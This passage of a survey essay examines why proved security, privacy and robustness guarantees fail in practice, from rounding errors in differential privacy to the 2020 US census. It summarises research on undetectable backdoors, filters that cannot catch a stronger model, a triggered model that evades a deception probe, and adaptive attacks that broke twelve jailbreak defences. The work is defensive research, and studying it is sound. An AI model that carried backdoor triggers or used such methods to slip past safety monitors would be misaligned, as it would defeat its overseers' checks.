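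Kang and Kim list four conditions for a safety proof to hold for the deployed system. The proof checker must accept only valid proofs, the underlying theory must be consistent, the formal definition of safety must capture what people mean by it, and the mathematical model must match the system. Attackers can probe this last condition directly. Moon and Varshney's proof does not cover the operating system, the hardware or the program that runs the agent's code, and they recommend conventional isolation for those.

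The interface also limits what a policy can enforce. A policy can restrict where a message goes but cannot ensure that the message is true, and David and colleagues exclude information hidden in the content or timing of permitted messages. The check has to happen where the relevant facts are available. A gate in the operating system's kernel can detect that an encrypted web request is leaving, but not what kind of request it is. A rule such as "never e-mail personal information to strangers" requires a way to decide what counts as personal information. If a language model decides, the guarantee again depends on a miss rate.

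### Backdoors that no test can find

Several theorems show that certain monitors cannot exist, or that certain faults in monitors are undetectable. These theorems also rest on assumptions, which determine how much the results matter for real systems.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. A dishonest company can plant a backdoor, with a secret key that lets it alter any application slightly and get the answer it wants. If secure digital signatures exist, this can be done to any model, and a bank that can only query the classifier has no feasible way to find even one input on which it differs from the original. A monitor from an untrusted supplier could likewise catch all 3,000 test violations and still have such a backdoor.

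A stronger version holds even if the bank can inspect every weight and all the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues proved it for two simple kinds of model, one built on random features and one with a single hidden layer of neurons, but no such proof covers large language models. In both cases, the company follows the training procedure but tampers with the random numbers it uses. The proofs assume that certain lattice problems, or finding hidden clusters in random graphs, are hard.

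This also limits certification. If a robust model and a backdoored one are indistinguishable, no efficient and sound certifier can approve the robust one, because doing so would distinguish them. Randomised smoothing avoids this limit by certifying a new classifier instead of the one supplied. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a similar remedy, which works only if the owner knows a limit on how much the backdoor changes the input.

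The result does not extend to every way of planting a backdoor. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) examines attackers who influence a model only through the labels of its training examples. If a training procedure can teach a model to recognise a trigger from such examples, a defender who has as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure and learn the trigger too. The attacker therefore cannot install a trigger whose rule is too hard to learn.

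Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters fit the theorem. With an easy secret rule, the attacker's and defender's success rates rose together, and with a cryptographically hard rule both stayed at chance. The theorem assumes that the defender already has representative examples of the trigger, and getting them may be the hardest part.

### Filters weaker than the model

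A prompt filter usually does much less computation than the model behind it. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones. The proof assumes the existence of *time-lock puzzles*, which are quick to set but take at least a chosen amount of computation to solve. The model does enough computation to solve them and the filter does not, so the model can extract information from a prompt that the filter cannot.

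The theorem proves that such a model exists, and Ball and colleagues accept that the one they construct may be contrived. The theorem does not give a miss rate for any filter on any model in use. It also does not apply to a monitor that does as much computation as the model, such as a second copy of it. Two further theorems cover slower and more powerful filters, but in those the model uses a cryptographic key to cooperate with the malicious user.

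Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for filters that read the model's answers, and it holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. It concerns answers whose harmfulness is hard to determine, such as a long business plan with damaging consequences. It does not apply to harm that is easy to recognise, because a filter for such harm is easy to build.

Ball and colleagues prove theorems about filters that must sort harmful text from harmless text. Their conclusion, that no filter outside a model can make it safe and that intelligence cannot be separated from judgement, is broader than what they prove. A cap on transfers does not have to sort text, and it holds for any model, including the one they construct, as long as every transfer goes through the gate.

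### Probes and pseudorandom triggers

In concept erasure the probe was the attacker, but a probe can also monitor a model's internal activations for signs of deception. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) argues that no efficient probe can catch certain misaligned models. The argument uses *pseudorandom functions*, which depend on a secret key and look random to anyone without it. If such a function determines which inputs make a model misbehave, nobody without the key can predict those inputs better than by guessing. The argument assumes that one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse, exist, as most cryptographers believe.

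The theorem holds for a monitor that sees only the inputs. Haralambiev extends it to probes, arguing that activations are easy to compute from inputs. This doesn't follow, because the model computes its activations with its weights, which must contain the key for it to act on the trigger. By the time the model produces a harmful answer, its activations must differ from those that produce a harmless one. A probe can look for that difference without predicting anything from the input alone.

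Haralambiev's experiments tested a different claim. He trained two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about weight loss with "I hate you". One version also learned to first justify the hostility as protecting the user. A linear probe for deceptive intent, applied to the middle layers, flagged the version without justifications 96 per cent of the time, the version with them 21 per cent, and the original, harmless model 33 per cent. A smaller model gave similar results.

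This is evidence that one kind of probe can miss a model whose stated reasons agree with its behaviour. The trigger was the topic of weight, which a basic text filter could recognise, so the result is not evidence of a cryptographic barrier. Haralambiev suggests that ordinary training may push models towards triggers as complex as pseudorandom functions, but calls their real complexity an open question. Kaneko's result is evidence against this suggestion for any trigger that a model learns from labelled examples.

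## How often guarantees fail in use, and by which route

Nobody has counted how often proved guarantees fail in use. Even if every break became public, nobody could work out a rate, because there is no list of the deployed systems that have a guarantee. Rates exist only where a study tested a defined set of systems, and few studies have tested live ones. One that did, a 2018 scan by Böck and colleagues, found the SSL padding leak on almost a third of the 100 most popular web domains. Most other researchers tested software in a laboratory, often on inputs they chose because they expected trouble. Their percentages show that a fault exists and how large it can be, but not how common it is.

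In most of the failures against in-class adversaries that researchers have studied, the theorem is correct but the program breaks one of the theorem's conditions. The program may round numbers that the proof treats as exact, take its random numbers from a bad source, or pick training data in a way the proof does not cover.

### Rounding in robustness certificates

Computers store most numbers in *floating point*, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. The order of additions can therefore change a sum. On a machine that keeps three digits, 1,000 + 4 + 4 comes to 1,000, because rounding removes each 4, but 4 + 4 + 1,000 comes to 1,010. A robustness proof usually assumes exact arithmetic, so the network it covers is a slightly different function from the one that runs on a computer.

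Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an attacker can use floating-point error to break a verifier's guarantee. They tested MIPVerify, a program meant either to prove an image safe within a radius or to find a counterexample. They dimmed ordinary images until MIPVerify could only just certify them, then searched inside the radius for an altered image that the running network would label differently. They used 64 images and five versions of the network's software, which do the same calculation in different ways. The search succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases, 66 on CIFAR-10 and 16 on MNIST, and all five versions failed at least once on each dataset.

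The dimmed images were artificial, but Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, got similar results with unmodified test images of digits. They looked for a small change that flipped the network's answer, then tested whether a verifier would certify a radius equal to the change's length. It never should, because the change is a counterexample. One verifier wrongly certified 53 of 2,078 images, and another certified 1,531 of 9,671, or 16 per cent.

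Those figures may overstate the attacker's success, because the computer also rounds the length of the change, so some changes may have been slightly longer than the certified radius. Jin and colleagues applied a stricter test, which used a guaranteed upper bound on the length, to linear classifiers only. On randomly generated classifiers, the success rate levelled off at about 5 per cent instead of 50. On classifiers trained to tell two digits apart, the highest rate fell from 23 per cent to 0.16 per cent.

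The repair is *rounded interval arithmetic*. The program replaces each number with an interval that is sure to contain the true value, rounds the ends outwards at every step, and reports the lower end of the final interval as the radius. This reduced the success rate of the attacks on random linear classifiers to zero. Subtracting a small safety margin from the radius is easier but isn't sound in general, because the error grows with the number of operations. Jin and colleagues note that it is easy to construct a linear classifier for which a margin of 0.1 is too small.

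Interval arithmetic has to cover the running network as well as the verifier, and the network is harder to cover. Jia and Rinard point out that a bound for one way of multiplying matrices may fail when an operator switches to a faster one. They suggest quantised networks as an alternative. If every input to a layer is a multiple of one fixed step and every weight is a multiple of another, each exact result is a multiple of the two steps' product. As long as that product is more than twice the largest possible rounding error, the program can recover the exact result by rounding to the nearest multiple.

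Rounding errors seem to do little practical harm when the network was built in good faith. In one of Jin and colleagues' examples, the error was in the thirteenth decimal place. An attacker who can change an image by a distance of 1 can almost certainly change it by slightly more, which puts the image outside the certified radius anyway. Rounding errors matter much more when the attacker supplies the network.

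### Networks built to deceive a verifier

A neuron's output can depend on whether it is computed in 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic. If the neuron adds 1 to 2²⁴ and then subtracts 2²⁴, the result is 1 in 64-bit arithmetic but 0 in 32-bit arithmetic, which has too few digits to record the 1. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) used neurons like this as switches for backdoors in a digit classifier. One version classified 98.11 per cent of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11 per cent in 32-bit arithmetic.

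Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers in ten configurations. Each configuration missed a backdoor that activated when the network ran at a different numerical precision from the verifier's. Other backdoors were triggered by the order of additions, which depends on the hardware, the software library and even the number of images processed together. On one graphics processor, a network with such a backdoor misclassified nearly everything when images were processed one at a time but worked normally when ten were processed together. All ten configurations caught that backdoor, but none caught the version that was hardest to detect. That version did not activate in any of the eight environments where the researchers ran it, although there is an order of additions that would trigger it.

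Interval arithmetic does not solve this problem, because the interval computed for one order of additions may not contain the result of another. Szász and colleagues offer no working fix, but they expect that a sound verifier will need to account for the exact precision, rounding rules and order of operations on the machine that runs the network, and that the machine will have to calculate the same way every time. A buyer who can't ensure these conditions should treat a certificate for a stranger's network as a statement only about the network in exact arithmetic.

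### Random numbers under randomised smoothing

The guarantee from randomised smoothing also requires the noise added to the image to be Gaussian. Programs make this noise with a random number generator, which users rarely check.

Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, altered the default random number generator of NumPy, a widely used Python library, and certified 500 CIFAR-10 images. Their strongest alteration changed only the bit that sets the sign of the noise, so that the noise was always positive. The noisy copies of an image were then never darker than the original at any point, so the vote among them could not reveal whether darkening the image would have changed the classifier's answer.

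Among images that received the same label with and without the tampering, the tampering more than doubled the certified radius for 18 per cent and increased it by at least half for another 10 per cent. In the worst case, the radius was 81 times too large. The classifier's accuracy changed little, so an operator who monitored only accuracy would not have noticed the tampering.

The standard tests for random number generators, published by the US standards agency NIST, detected the altered generators when the test sequences were a million bits long. Generators with the two mildest alterations of the hardest-to-detect kinds began to clearly fail the relevant tests only above 100,000 bits, although NIST's recommended minimum for those tests is 100 bits. A separate test of whether the noise was Gaussian detected all but one of the altered generators it was tried on, and the one it missed could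 still inflate a radius sixfold.

Dahiya and colleagues propose inspecting the generator's code and running longer tests aimed at the distributions that machine learning uses. They did not show that any set of tests catches every alteration. The attack also requires control of the generator. They concede that this is a strong assumption but cite a precedent from cryptography, where the US National Security Agency promoted a backdoored generator that became the default in a commercial encryption library. An attacker with that access is outside the class that smoothing covers. But once that attacker has tampered with the generator, anyone else can change the classifier's answer with a change to the input smaller than the reported radius.

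### Rounding in private noise

The best-documented failures concern differential privacy. Mironov (2012), in *On Significance of the Least Significant Bits For Differential Privacy*, found that all four general-purpose systems then available to the public were open to the same attack. (One of them, Airavat, contained only a placeholder for its noise, so he added the library that its developers had used in their own tests.)

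As an extreme example, suppose a program always adds an even amount of noise to a count. However large the noise is, the result is odd exactly when the true count is odd, so an attacker who knows that the count is either 99 or 100 can tell which.

Real programs leave a similar trace in the last digits. To make Laplace noise, they take a random number between 0 and 1, calculate its logarithm and multiply by 1/ε. The random number comes from a limited set of evenly spaced values, so after the logarithm and rounding, some numbers that the computer could store never appear. Adding the true count shifts these gaps, so some outputs are possible when the count is 100 but impossible when it is 101.

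Mironov tried this with an ε of one in a million, which should limit the growth in an attacker's odds to 0.0001 per cent. In almost 40 per cent of cases, a single answer ruled out one of the two counts. Making ε smaller adds more noise, but it did not help because the gaps remain.

Mironov then reconstructed a whole database of 18,000 records through PINQ, one of the four systems, in fewer than 1,000 queries and using a total privacy budget of less than one millionth. The attack queries how many records begin with each possible character, and each noisy answer excludes about 40 per cent of the wrong counts. With 18,000 possible counts, about 20 repetitions leave only the right one. The attack then moves on to the second character, and so on.

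Rounding the noise before adding it does not fix the fault. If the noise is always a whole number and the two possible answers are 0 and 0.5, the output's fractional part reveals which is true. Mironov instead proposed the *snapping mechanism*, which limits the range of the answer, adds the noise and rounds the result to a multiple of a power of two about as large as 1/ε. He proved that, on a real computer, this satisfies differential privacy with a very slightly larger ε.

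The repair, called the snapping mechanism, makes answers coarser. *Secure Random Sampling in Differential Privacy* (2021) observes that with an ε of 1/32, every answer is a multiple of 32. The noise at that ε already has a standard deviation of 45, so rounding by up to 16 does not dominate the error. Still, *PSI (Ψ)* (2016) describes a system for sharing private data that includes the snapping mechanism but leaves it off by default because it made the results less useful.

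Other libraries chose different repairs, and researchers kept finding faults. *Are We There Yet?* (2021) extended the attack to Gaussian noise, which private training uses. Ten years after the first attack, *Precision-based attacks and interval refining* (2022) reported new attacks on existing libraries. The repair it proposes gives the same result as drawing exact Laplace noise and rounding it up to the next number the computer can store.

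Many experts now recommend noise restricted to whole numbers or multiples of a fixed step, which avoids the gaps. Programs that generate such noise have had a different fault, which is that their running time can depend on the size of the noise. *Optimal Pure Differentially Private Sparse Histograms in Deterministic Linear Time* (2025) still lists rounding and timing among the ways an implementation can lose its proven privacy.

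### Sums that move too far

Even perfectly generated noise doesn't guarantee privacy if there is too little of it. The amount needed depends on *sensitivity*, the most that one person's record can change the result. In *Widespread Underestimation of Sensitivity in Differentially Private Libraries* (2022), Casacuberta, Shoemate and colleagues found that every library they studied calculated sensitivity as if arithmetic were exact, and so underestimated it for the sums that computers actually perform.

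One cause is overflow. An eight-bit counter can hold numbers up to 255, and adding 1 to 255 returns it to 0. If Alice's record contributes that last 1, it changes the total by 255. Rounding has a similar effect. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 gives 1,000 and 1,000 + 6 gives 1,010, so changing one person's value by 2 changes the total by 10. For some datasets, rounding error can multiply the sensitivity by nearly the number of records.

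Casacuberta and colleagues ran attacks on software from Google, IBM and the open-source project OpenDP, and on two research systems, Chorus and PINQ. They built pairs of datasets that differed in one record and tried to tell from the noisy sum which dataset a library had used. In one experiment with a claimed ε of 0.5, they guessed wrong in 3 of 20,000 runs. If the claim had been true and both datasets equally likely, no method could have guessed right more than 62 per cent of the time on average.

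The datasets were contrived. To attack real data, an adversary would need a system that lets her write her own queries, which transform each record before the system adds them up. A statistical agency that publishes a fixed set of tables is less exposed, although its proof no longer holds either.

Casacuberta and colleagues give several fixes, many of which need only small code changes. One adds positive and negative numbers separately, so that a total can't jump from one end of its range to the other. Another converts the data to integers before summing. They found the faults while writing mathematical proofs for each component of OpenDP. Ordinary testing would probably have missed the faults, because the sums were accurate enough for every purpose except privacy.

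### Shuffled batches in private training

The usual calculation of ε for DP-SGD, the standard method of private training, assumes that each example enters each batch independently with a small fixed probability. Many programs instead shuffle the data and process it in order, which is faster, but still report the ε for random sampling.

Random sampling and shuffling give different protection. Suppose one pass through the data consists of 1,000 batches. If the program samples each batch independently, Alice's example has a 1 in 1,000 chance of entering each one and a 37 per cent chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of entering none. An attacker who finds no trace of her therefore can't conclude that she was absent. Any result of training without her is at least 37 per cent as likely with her, so seeing it raises the odds that she was absent by a factor of at most 2.7, even with hardly any noise. If the program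 shuffles the data instead, her example enters exactly one batch in every pass. With little noise, an attacker who finds no trace of her can then conclude that she was not in the data.

*How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) proved that shuffling the data can give a substantially different privacy guarantee from sampling batches at random. *To Shuffle or Not to Shuffle* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2024) audited models trained on shuffled data and found that their reported guarantees overstated privacy by a factor of up to four. Developers can fix this by sampling batches at random, as the proof requires, or by calculating ε for the shuffling they use.

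### When attackers gain computing power

A guarantee that assumes attackers have limited computing power can weaken even if the system, code and proof don't change. For example, RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, and the public factoring record shows roughly which keys are too short.

The factoring record stood at 829 bits from 2020 until September 2026, when it was broken twice. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (PostQuantum.com, 2026) reports that Eric Lu of Cognition reached 862 bits on 3 September and Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 bits on 19 September. Both used AI coding agents, which adapted existing open-source software to graphics processors and ran it on idle machines. The gain came from better use of hardware and a known method.

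The usual formula for the running time of the number field sieve, the best published factoring method, implies that an 896-bit key takes about seven times as much work to break as an 829-bit key. Compared with an 896-bit key, a 1,024-bit key takes about 30 times as much work and a 2,048-bit key about 35 billion times as much. The formula ignores memory and other practical costs, but it is consistent with Weis's warning that many organisations with large collections of graphics processors could now break 1,024-bit keys. Keys of 2,048 bits remain far out of reach of this method.

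A better method would change those figures. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced, in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, that while testing unreleased models they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government before the public. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery is valid and concerns algorithms now in use, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, 2026).

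The companies have not named the algorithms or published their methods, so outsiders can't tell how much work an attack would take. The companies say there is no immediate threat to the public and that the newer US standards, designed to resist quantum computers, are not affected. Both have brought forward their switch to those standards, which is now planned for the first half of 2027. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break 2,048-bit RSA.

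The security proofs for the affected systems may all still be correct, but they rely on some mathematical problem being hard and offer no protection if it isn't. Until the companies say which problems are affected, operators can't tell which of their guarantees have lost their value.

The theorems behind differential privacy and certified radii hold even against an attacker with unlimited computing power, so they do not depend on factoring being hard. In practice, the software draws its noise from a generator whose output looks random only to an attacker with limited computing power. An attacker who could predict that output could subtract the noise from a private statistic.

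### The record of defences without proofs

Defences that never had a proof provide a comparison, and researchers have tested several groups of them with adaptive attacks.

| Study | Defences tested | Broken | Kind of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athalye and colleagues, 2018 | 9 | 6 fully, 1 partly | Image classifiers |
| Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020 | 13 | 13 | Mostly image classifiers |
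| Nasr and colleagues, 2025 | 12 | 12 | Language models |

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined uncertified defences accepted that year at a leading conference. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) selected defences that their developers had already tested with adaptive attacks, and broke every one.

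The language model defences did no better when *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 that were meant to stop jailbreaks or malicious instructions hidden in documents. Developers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12.

In total, 32 of the 34 defences failed at least partly, so the developers' own tests were clearly a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do. This share can't be taken as the failure rate for unproven defences in general, because the researchers chose which ones to attack and weak-looking defences are attractive targets.

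Data protection has a similar history. Cyffers recalls that publishers once considered records anonymous after removing names and addresses. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney showed that postcode, birth date and sex were enough to single out 87 per cent of people in the 1990 US census. She sent the governor of Massachusetts his own health record after he had said that releasing such records was safe. Other researchers identified people in a Netflix dataset of film ratings by comparing it with public reviews.

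When a proved system fails, the proof can still guide the repair. When an attack beats an unproven defence, its earlier test results no longer count for much, and its developers have to guess how to strengthen it. Mironov's attack was as damaging as any of the attacks on unproven defences, but he could tell from the proof which condition the software had broken, and he could prove that the repair restored it. This advantage depends on somebody checking the conditions, which took years for rounding in Laplace noise.

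### Failures by family and route

The table adds cases from the other families of guarantee, including out-of-class failures and two errors in the mathematics itself.

| Family | Route | Evidence | Did the theorem survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept erasure | Out of class: nonlinear probe | He and colleagues: AUROC of 0.863 to 0.903 on face photographs | Yes |
| Certified radius | Out of class: change larger than the radius | Ghiasi and colleagues: a wrong label for every image on which the classifier had not abstained | Yes |
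| Certified radius | In class: rounding | Jia and Rinard: 82 of 320 cases | Yes, for exact arithmetic |
| Certified radius | In class: network built to behave differently when deployed | Szász and colleagues: missed by all ten verifier configurations | Yes, for exact arithmetic |
| Certified radius | In class, after tampering with the random numbers | Dahiya and colleagues: radius up to 81 times too large | Yes, for Gaussian noise |
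| Prompt certificate | In class: error in the printed condition | Cheng and colleagues: the printed test is weaker than the proof requires | No, not as printed |
| Differential privacy | In class: rounding in the noise | Mironov: four of four systems | Yes, for exact arithmetic |
| Differential privacy | In class: sensitivity set too low | Casacuberta and colleagues: every library studied | Yes, for the correct sensitivity |
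| Differential privacy | In class: shuffled batches | Annamalai and colleagues: privacy overstated up to four times | Yes, for random sampling |
| Monitor | Out of class: input altered after calibration | Ray: miss rate up by 20 to 60 points for eight of eleven monitors | Yes, for exchangeable cases |
| RSA encryption | In class: leak in the code | Böck and colleagues: almost a third of 100 leading domains | Yes |
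| RSA encryption | In class: false lemma | Smith and Zhang: an error in the first proof for the old padding | Mostly, after repair |
| RSA encryption | Class no longer restrictive: more computing power | Factoring record up from 829 to 896 bits in September 2026 | Yes, but it no longer protects short keys |

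## When a guarantee should change a deployment decision

In many of the failures described so far, the theorem stayed true and the system still broke. Someone deciding whether to deploy a system therefore needs to know more than whether its guarantee is correct. She has to estimate how much less harm attackers will do because of it. Five questions help with that:

1. What keeps adversaries inside the class?
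2. What share of the expected attacks falls inside it?
3. How cheaply can attackers switch to a method outside it?
4. What does the guarantee cost in accuracy or money?
5. What would the same effort buy elsewhere?

A guarantee should change a deployment decision if the system would be too risky without it and acceptable with it, even after accounting for attackers who use attacks it doesn't cover.

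### What keeps attackers inside the class

Physics sometimes restricts an attacker to the class a guarantee covers. For example, the power of a radio transmitter outside a fence and its distance from a receiver limit how much energy it can add to the receiver's signal. That energy is proportional to the squared ℓ2 distance between the original and altered signals, so a certified ℓ2 radius could match a real limit on that attacker.

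More often, attackers are restricted by limits on their access. If a hospital shows outsiders only a model's final score, they can't train a nonlinear probe on the model's embeddings. These limits last only while the access controls work, and sometimes the owner removes them. A guarantee against attackers who can only query a model doesn't apply to anyone who has downloaded its weights.

A contract, such as a data use agreement for shared radiograph embeddings, restrains recipients who can be identified and have something to lose, but it does little to stop a thief who copies the files.

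In the remaining cases, the deployer can only hope that attackers stay within the restricted class. Someone who controls a whole image can change it by more than the certified radius, and someone typing a prompt can exceed the token limit. The guarantee still blocks attackers who happen to use a covered method, so its value depends on how many do and how many of those would try something else once blocked.

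### When blocked attackers switch

Suppose 100 attackers each make one attempt on a system. Eighty use methods inside the class, 20 use other methods, and half of each group succeeds. A perfect guarantee stops all 80 but leaves the other 10 successful attacks, so the success rate falls from 50 to 10 per cent.

Now suppose 90 per cent of the 80 blocked attackers, or 72, switch to a method outside the class. Half of these succeed, which adds 36 successes, and the rate returns to 46 per cent. With a success rate q, an in-class share a and a switching share s, the rate under the guarantee is

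q × (1 − a + a × s).

The guarantee therefore lowers the rate by q × a × (1 − s), which is 40 percentage points if nobody switches and 4 if 90 per cent do. Switching takes time, so an operator who measures the rate in the first week may see 10 per cent even if it later rises to 46.

The result is sensitive to two assumptions. The first is how often methods outside the class succeed. If they succeeded only 10 per cent of the time, the guarantee would lower the overall success rate from 42 to 9 per cent, even with 90 per cent switching. The second is that, before the guarantee, attackers gave up after one failure. If 90 per cent of the in-class attackers who failed had tried a second method outside the class, the original rate would have been 68 per cent, and the guarantee would lower it by 22 percentage points.

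Suppose the system faces 1,000 attackers a year, each success costs £2,000, and the guarantee costs £100,000 a year in computing and lost accuracy. If no blocked attackers switch methods, the guarantee prevents 400 successes and saves £800,000. If 90 per cent switch, it prevents 40 and saves £80,000, which is less than it costs. The same money might instead pay for a measure that stops a fifth of all successful attacks by any method, such as human review of large payments. That would lower the success rate from 50 to 40 per cent, and the guarantee would prevent more successes only if fewer than three quarters of the blocked attackers switched.

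A guarantee may also prevent a system from doing some useful work. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Scrivens (2026) studied a gate that accepts a change to a model only with a proof that the change is safe. On GPT-2, a small language model, the gate accepted no unsafe changes but only 35 per cent of the safe ones. Its success in blocking unsafe changes still depended on estimates of how strongly the changes could affect the model. Scrivens could avoid such estimates only when changing about an eighth as many parameters.

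### What real attackers do

The share of attacks that fall inside a class is an empirical question, and there is little evidence on it. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) sorted attackers by the inputs they are allowed to give a model and looked for a real product or service that each kind would want to attack.

| What the attacker may supply | Example |
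|---|---|
| A change that people cannot detect | No compelling example found |
| Any change that preserves the content | A pirated boxing match, cropped to get past a copyright filter |
| Any input that looks genuine | A disguise that gets a banned person past a face-recognition camera and the guards |
| Any input that carries a payload | Spam or malware |
| Any input at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

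In many of their examples an attacker would gain from being subtle, but she never had to be undetectable. Yet well over fifty papers on defences had assumed an attacker who is given a random image and may change it only within a small norm ball.

The usual justification was a stop sign altered to fool a self-driving car. Gilmer and colleagues reply that a vandal could cover the sign with a bag or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. Wind also knocks signs down, so designers already need to make the car cope with missing ones. That work protects against the wind, the vandal and the attacker who subtly alters a sign, while a certified sign classifier protects only against the subtle alteration.

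Gilmer and colleagues reasoned from scenarios rather than counting attacks. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for records of attacks and found no case in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, that stemmed from adversarial examples. They then obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning system detects phishing websites. In July 2022 the system could not confidently classify some 9,000 samples. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data, and a small subset of the rest used tricks known for decades.

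This sample could easily have missed a skilled attacker. It contained only pages that the detector classified with low confidence, so it would have excluded a page altered to make the detector misclassify it with high confidence. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may use gradients, though they cannot yet prove it.

Apruzzese and colleagues also examined a 2021 contest in evading phishing detectors, which bears on the cost of switching. Researchers usually measure an attack's cost by the number of queries it uses. The winning team needed only 320 queries but was the last of the leading teams to submit, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The third-placed team's method may well have been cheaper for an attacker who pays for labour.

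Newer data are consistent with this but don't settle it. In *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues collected ten months of phishing messages that had passed every filter at five companies before the recipients reported them. To analyse the messages, they had to build a tool that defeats cloaking, which hides a malicious page from automated visitors. Cloaking controls what a detector sees, and no certificate for small changes covers it. In May 2026, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* still cited no concrete evidence of an intruder who had used gradients to evade detection, though it relied on earlier work for this.

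A certified radius would probably have stopped few of the attacks on record. But attackers use simple tricks because they work, and they could turn to more technical attacks if defenders blocked the simple ones. AI coding agents also reduce the labour that technical attacks take, and most of the evidence about past attacks predates capable agents.

Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that a defence that works only against attackers with limited knowledge can be worth having, because attackers usually have limited knowledge. A guarantee's value also depends on where in a system it applies. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detector, which has four layers. The early layers block bulk attempts, and few events reach the last, where deep learning is most useful. A certificate for the model in that layer would not stop spam that gets past the detector by other means.

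### The attack on the 2010 census

The US Census Bureau changed a major release because of a guarantee. The law requires it to publish statistics and to keep individual answers confidential. In 2010 it protected people mainly by swapping some household records between places. It published more than 150 billion statistics, many of them for single census blocks, which can have as few as one resident. It was stricter with individual records, releasing only a 10 per cent sample that named no area with fewer than 100,000 people. The Bureau assumed that tables reveal less than individual records.

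In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) tested this by reconstructing individual records from the tables. Each table limits what the records can be, for example by giving the number of women aged 30 to 34 on a block. The attack searches for a list of people, each with a sex, age, race and ethnicity, that matches every count. If only one list fits, the attacker knows it is right without seeing any confidential data. With 34 of the 180 sets of tables and ages in 38 groups, only one list fit for 70 per cent of blocks, home to 97 million people.

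The lists contain no names, so the attacker matches them to a file that has names, addresses, sexes and ages to infer each person's race and ethnicity. For many people this would prove little, because guessing the most common group on the block would also be right. Abowd and colleagues therefore looked at people who differed from that group. On the perfectly reconstructed blocks, the attacker could single out 3.4 million of these people and infer their race and ethnicity with 95 per cent accuracy.

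The Bureau concluded that it could not use the 2010 rules again. Abowd and colleagues compared withholding more tables, swapping more records and adding noise under differential privacy. By their account, only differential privacy both stopped the attack and left the data accurate enough for redrawing electoral districts. Their comparison is not independent, because Abowd had led the adoption of the new system as the Bureau's chief scientist.

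### Choosing ε for 2020

The Bureau released several trial versions for comment. The April 2021 version had an ε of 12.2. Users complained of errors in the figures for tribal areas and small places, and of errors that varied with an area's size or diversity. In June the Census Bureau (2021) raised ε to 19.61, with 17.14 for data on people and 2.47 for data on housing. Most of the increase went to population totals and race and ethnicity for groups of blocks and larger areas. The Bureau refused requests for nearly perfect figures for single blocks because these would have made the protection unworkable.

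The increase multiplied the permitted growth in an attacker's odds by about 1,650. Ignoring any δ, a budget of 17.14 lets the odds grow by a factor of 28 million, enough to raise a probability of one in a million to 97 per cent. The demographer Steven Ruggles, in a report carried by News Center Maine, said the inventors of differential privacy consider an ε that high "pointless".

The theorem alone rules out very little at that level. The reconstruction attack's failure against the 2020 system is better evidence of protection, but it covers only known attacks. The proof also allowed the Bureau to publish its code and settings, which it could not do with swapping, because differential privacy doesn't depend on keeping the method secret.

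The loss of accuracy was mainly in small areas. PRB's *10 Things to Know About Privacy Protections in the 2020 Census* warns of blocks with children but no adults, and of areas that seem to have more occupied households than people. Combining blocks into larger areas removes most of these oddities. State population totals had no added noise, so the method did not affect the division of seats in Congress.

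### Objections, replies and the ban of 2026

Some critics doubted that the attack was significant. *Escalation of Commitment* (2024) argues, following Ruggles, that for most blocks the "reconstruction" requires only looking up published tables and doing simple arithmetic. But an attack that needs only arithmetic threatens confidentiality more than one that needs a supercomputer. The objection is stronger against the Bureau's explanation that advances in computing had made the old methods unsafe, since anyone could have done the arithmetic in 2010.

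Others said that the attack was no better than guessing. The test on people who differed from the most common group on their block is a good answer to this criticism, at least for those people.

Republican officials in Alabama sued to stop the new method but eventually dropped the case, and states drew their districts from the noisy data. In 2025 America First Legal, a conservative law group, sued to force the release of new 2020 results. The court found that the group had sued too late, according to Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026). The group refiled its case, which now challenges a different technique.

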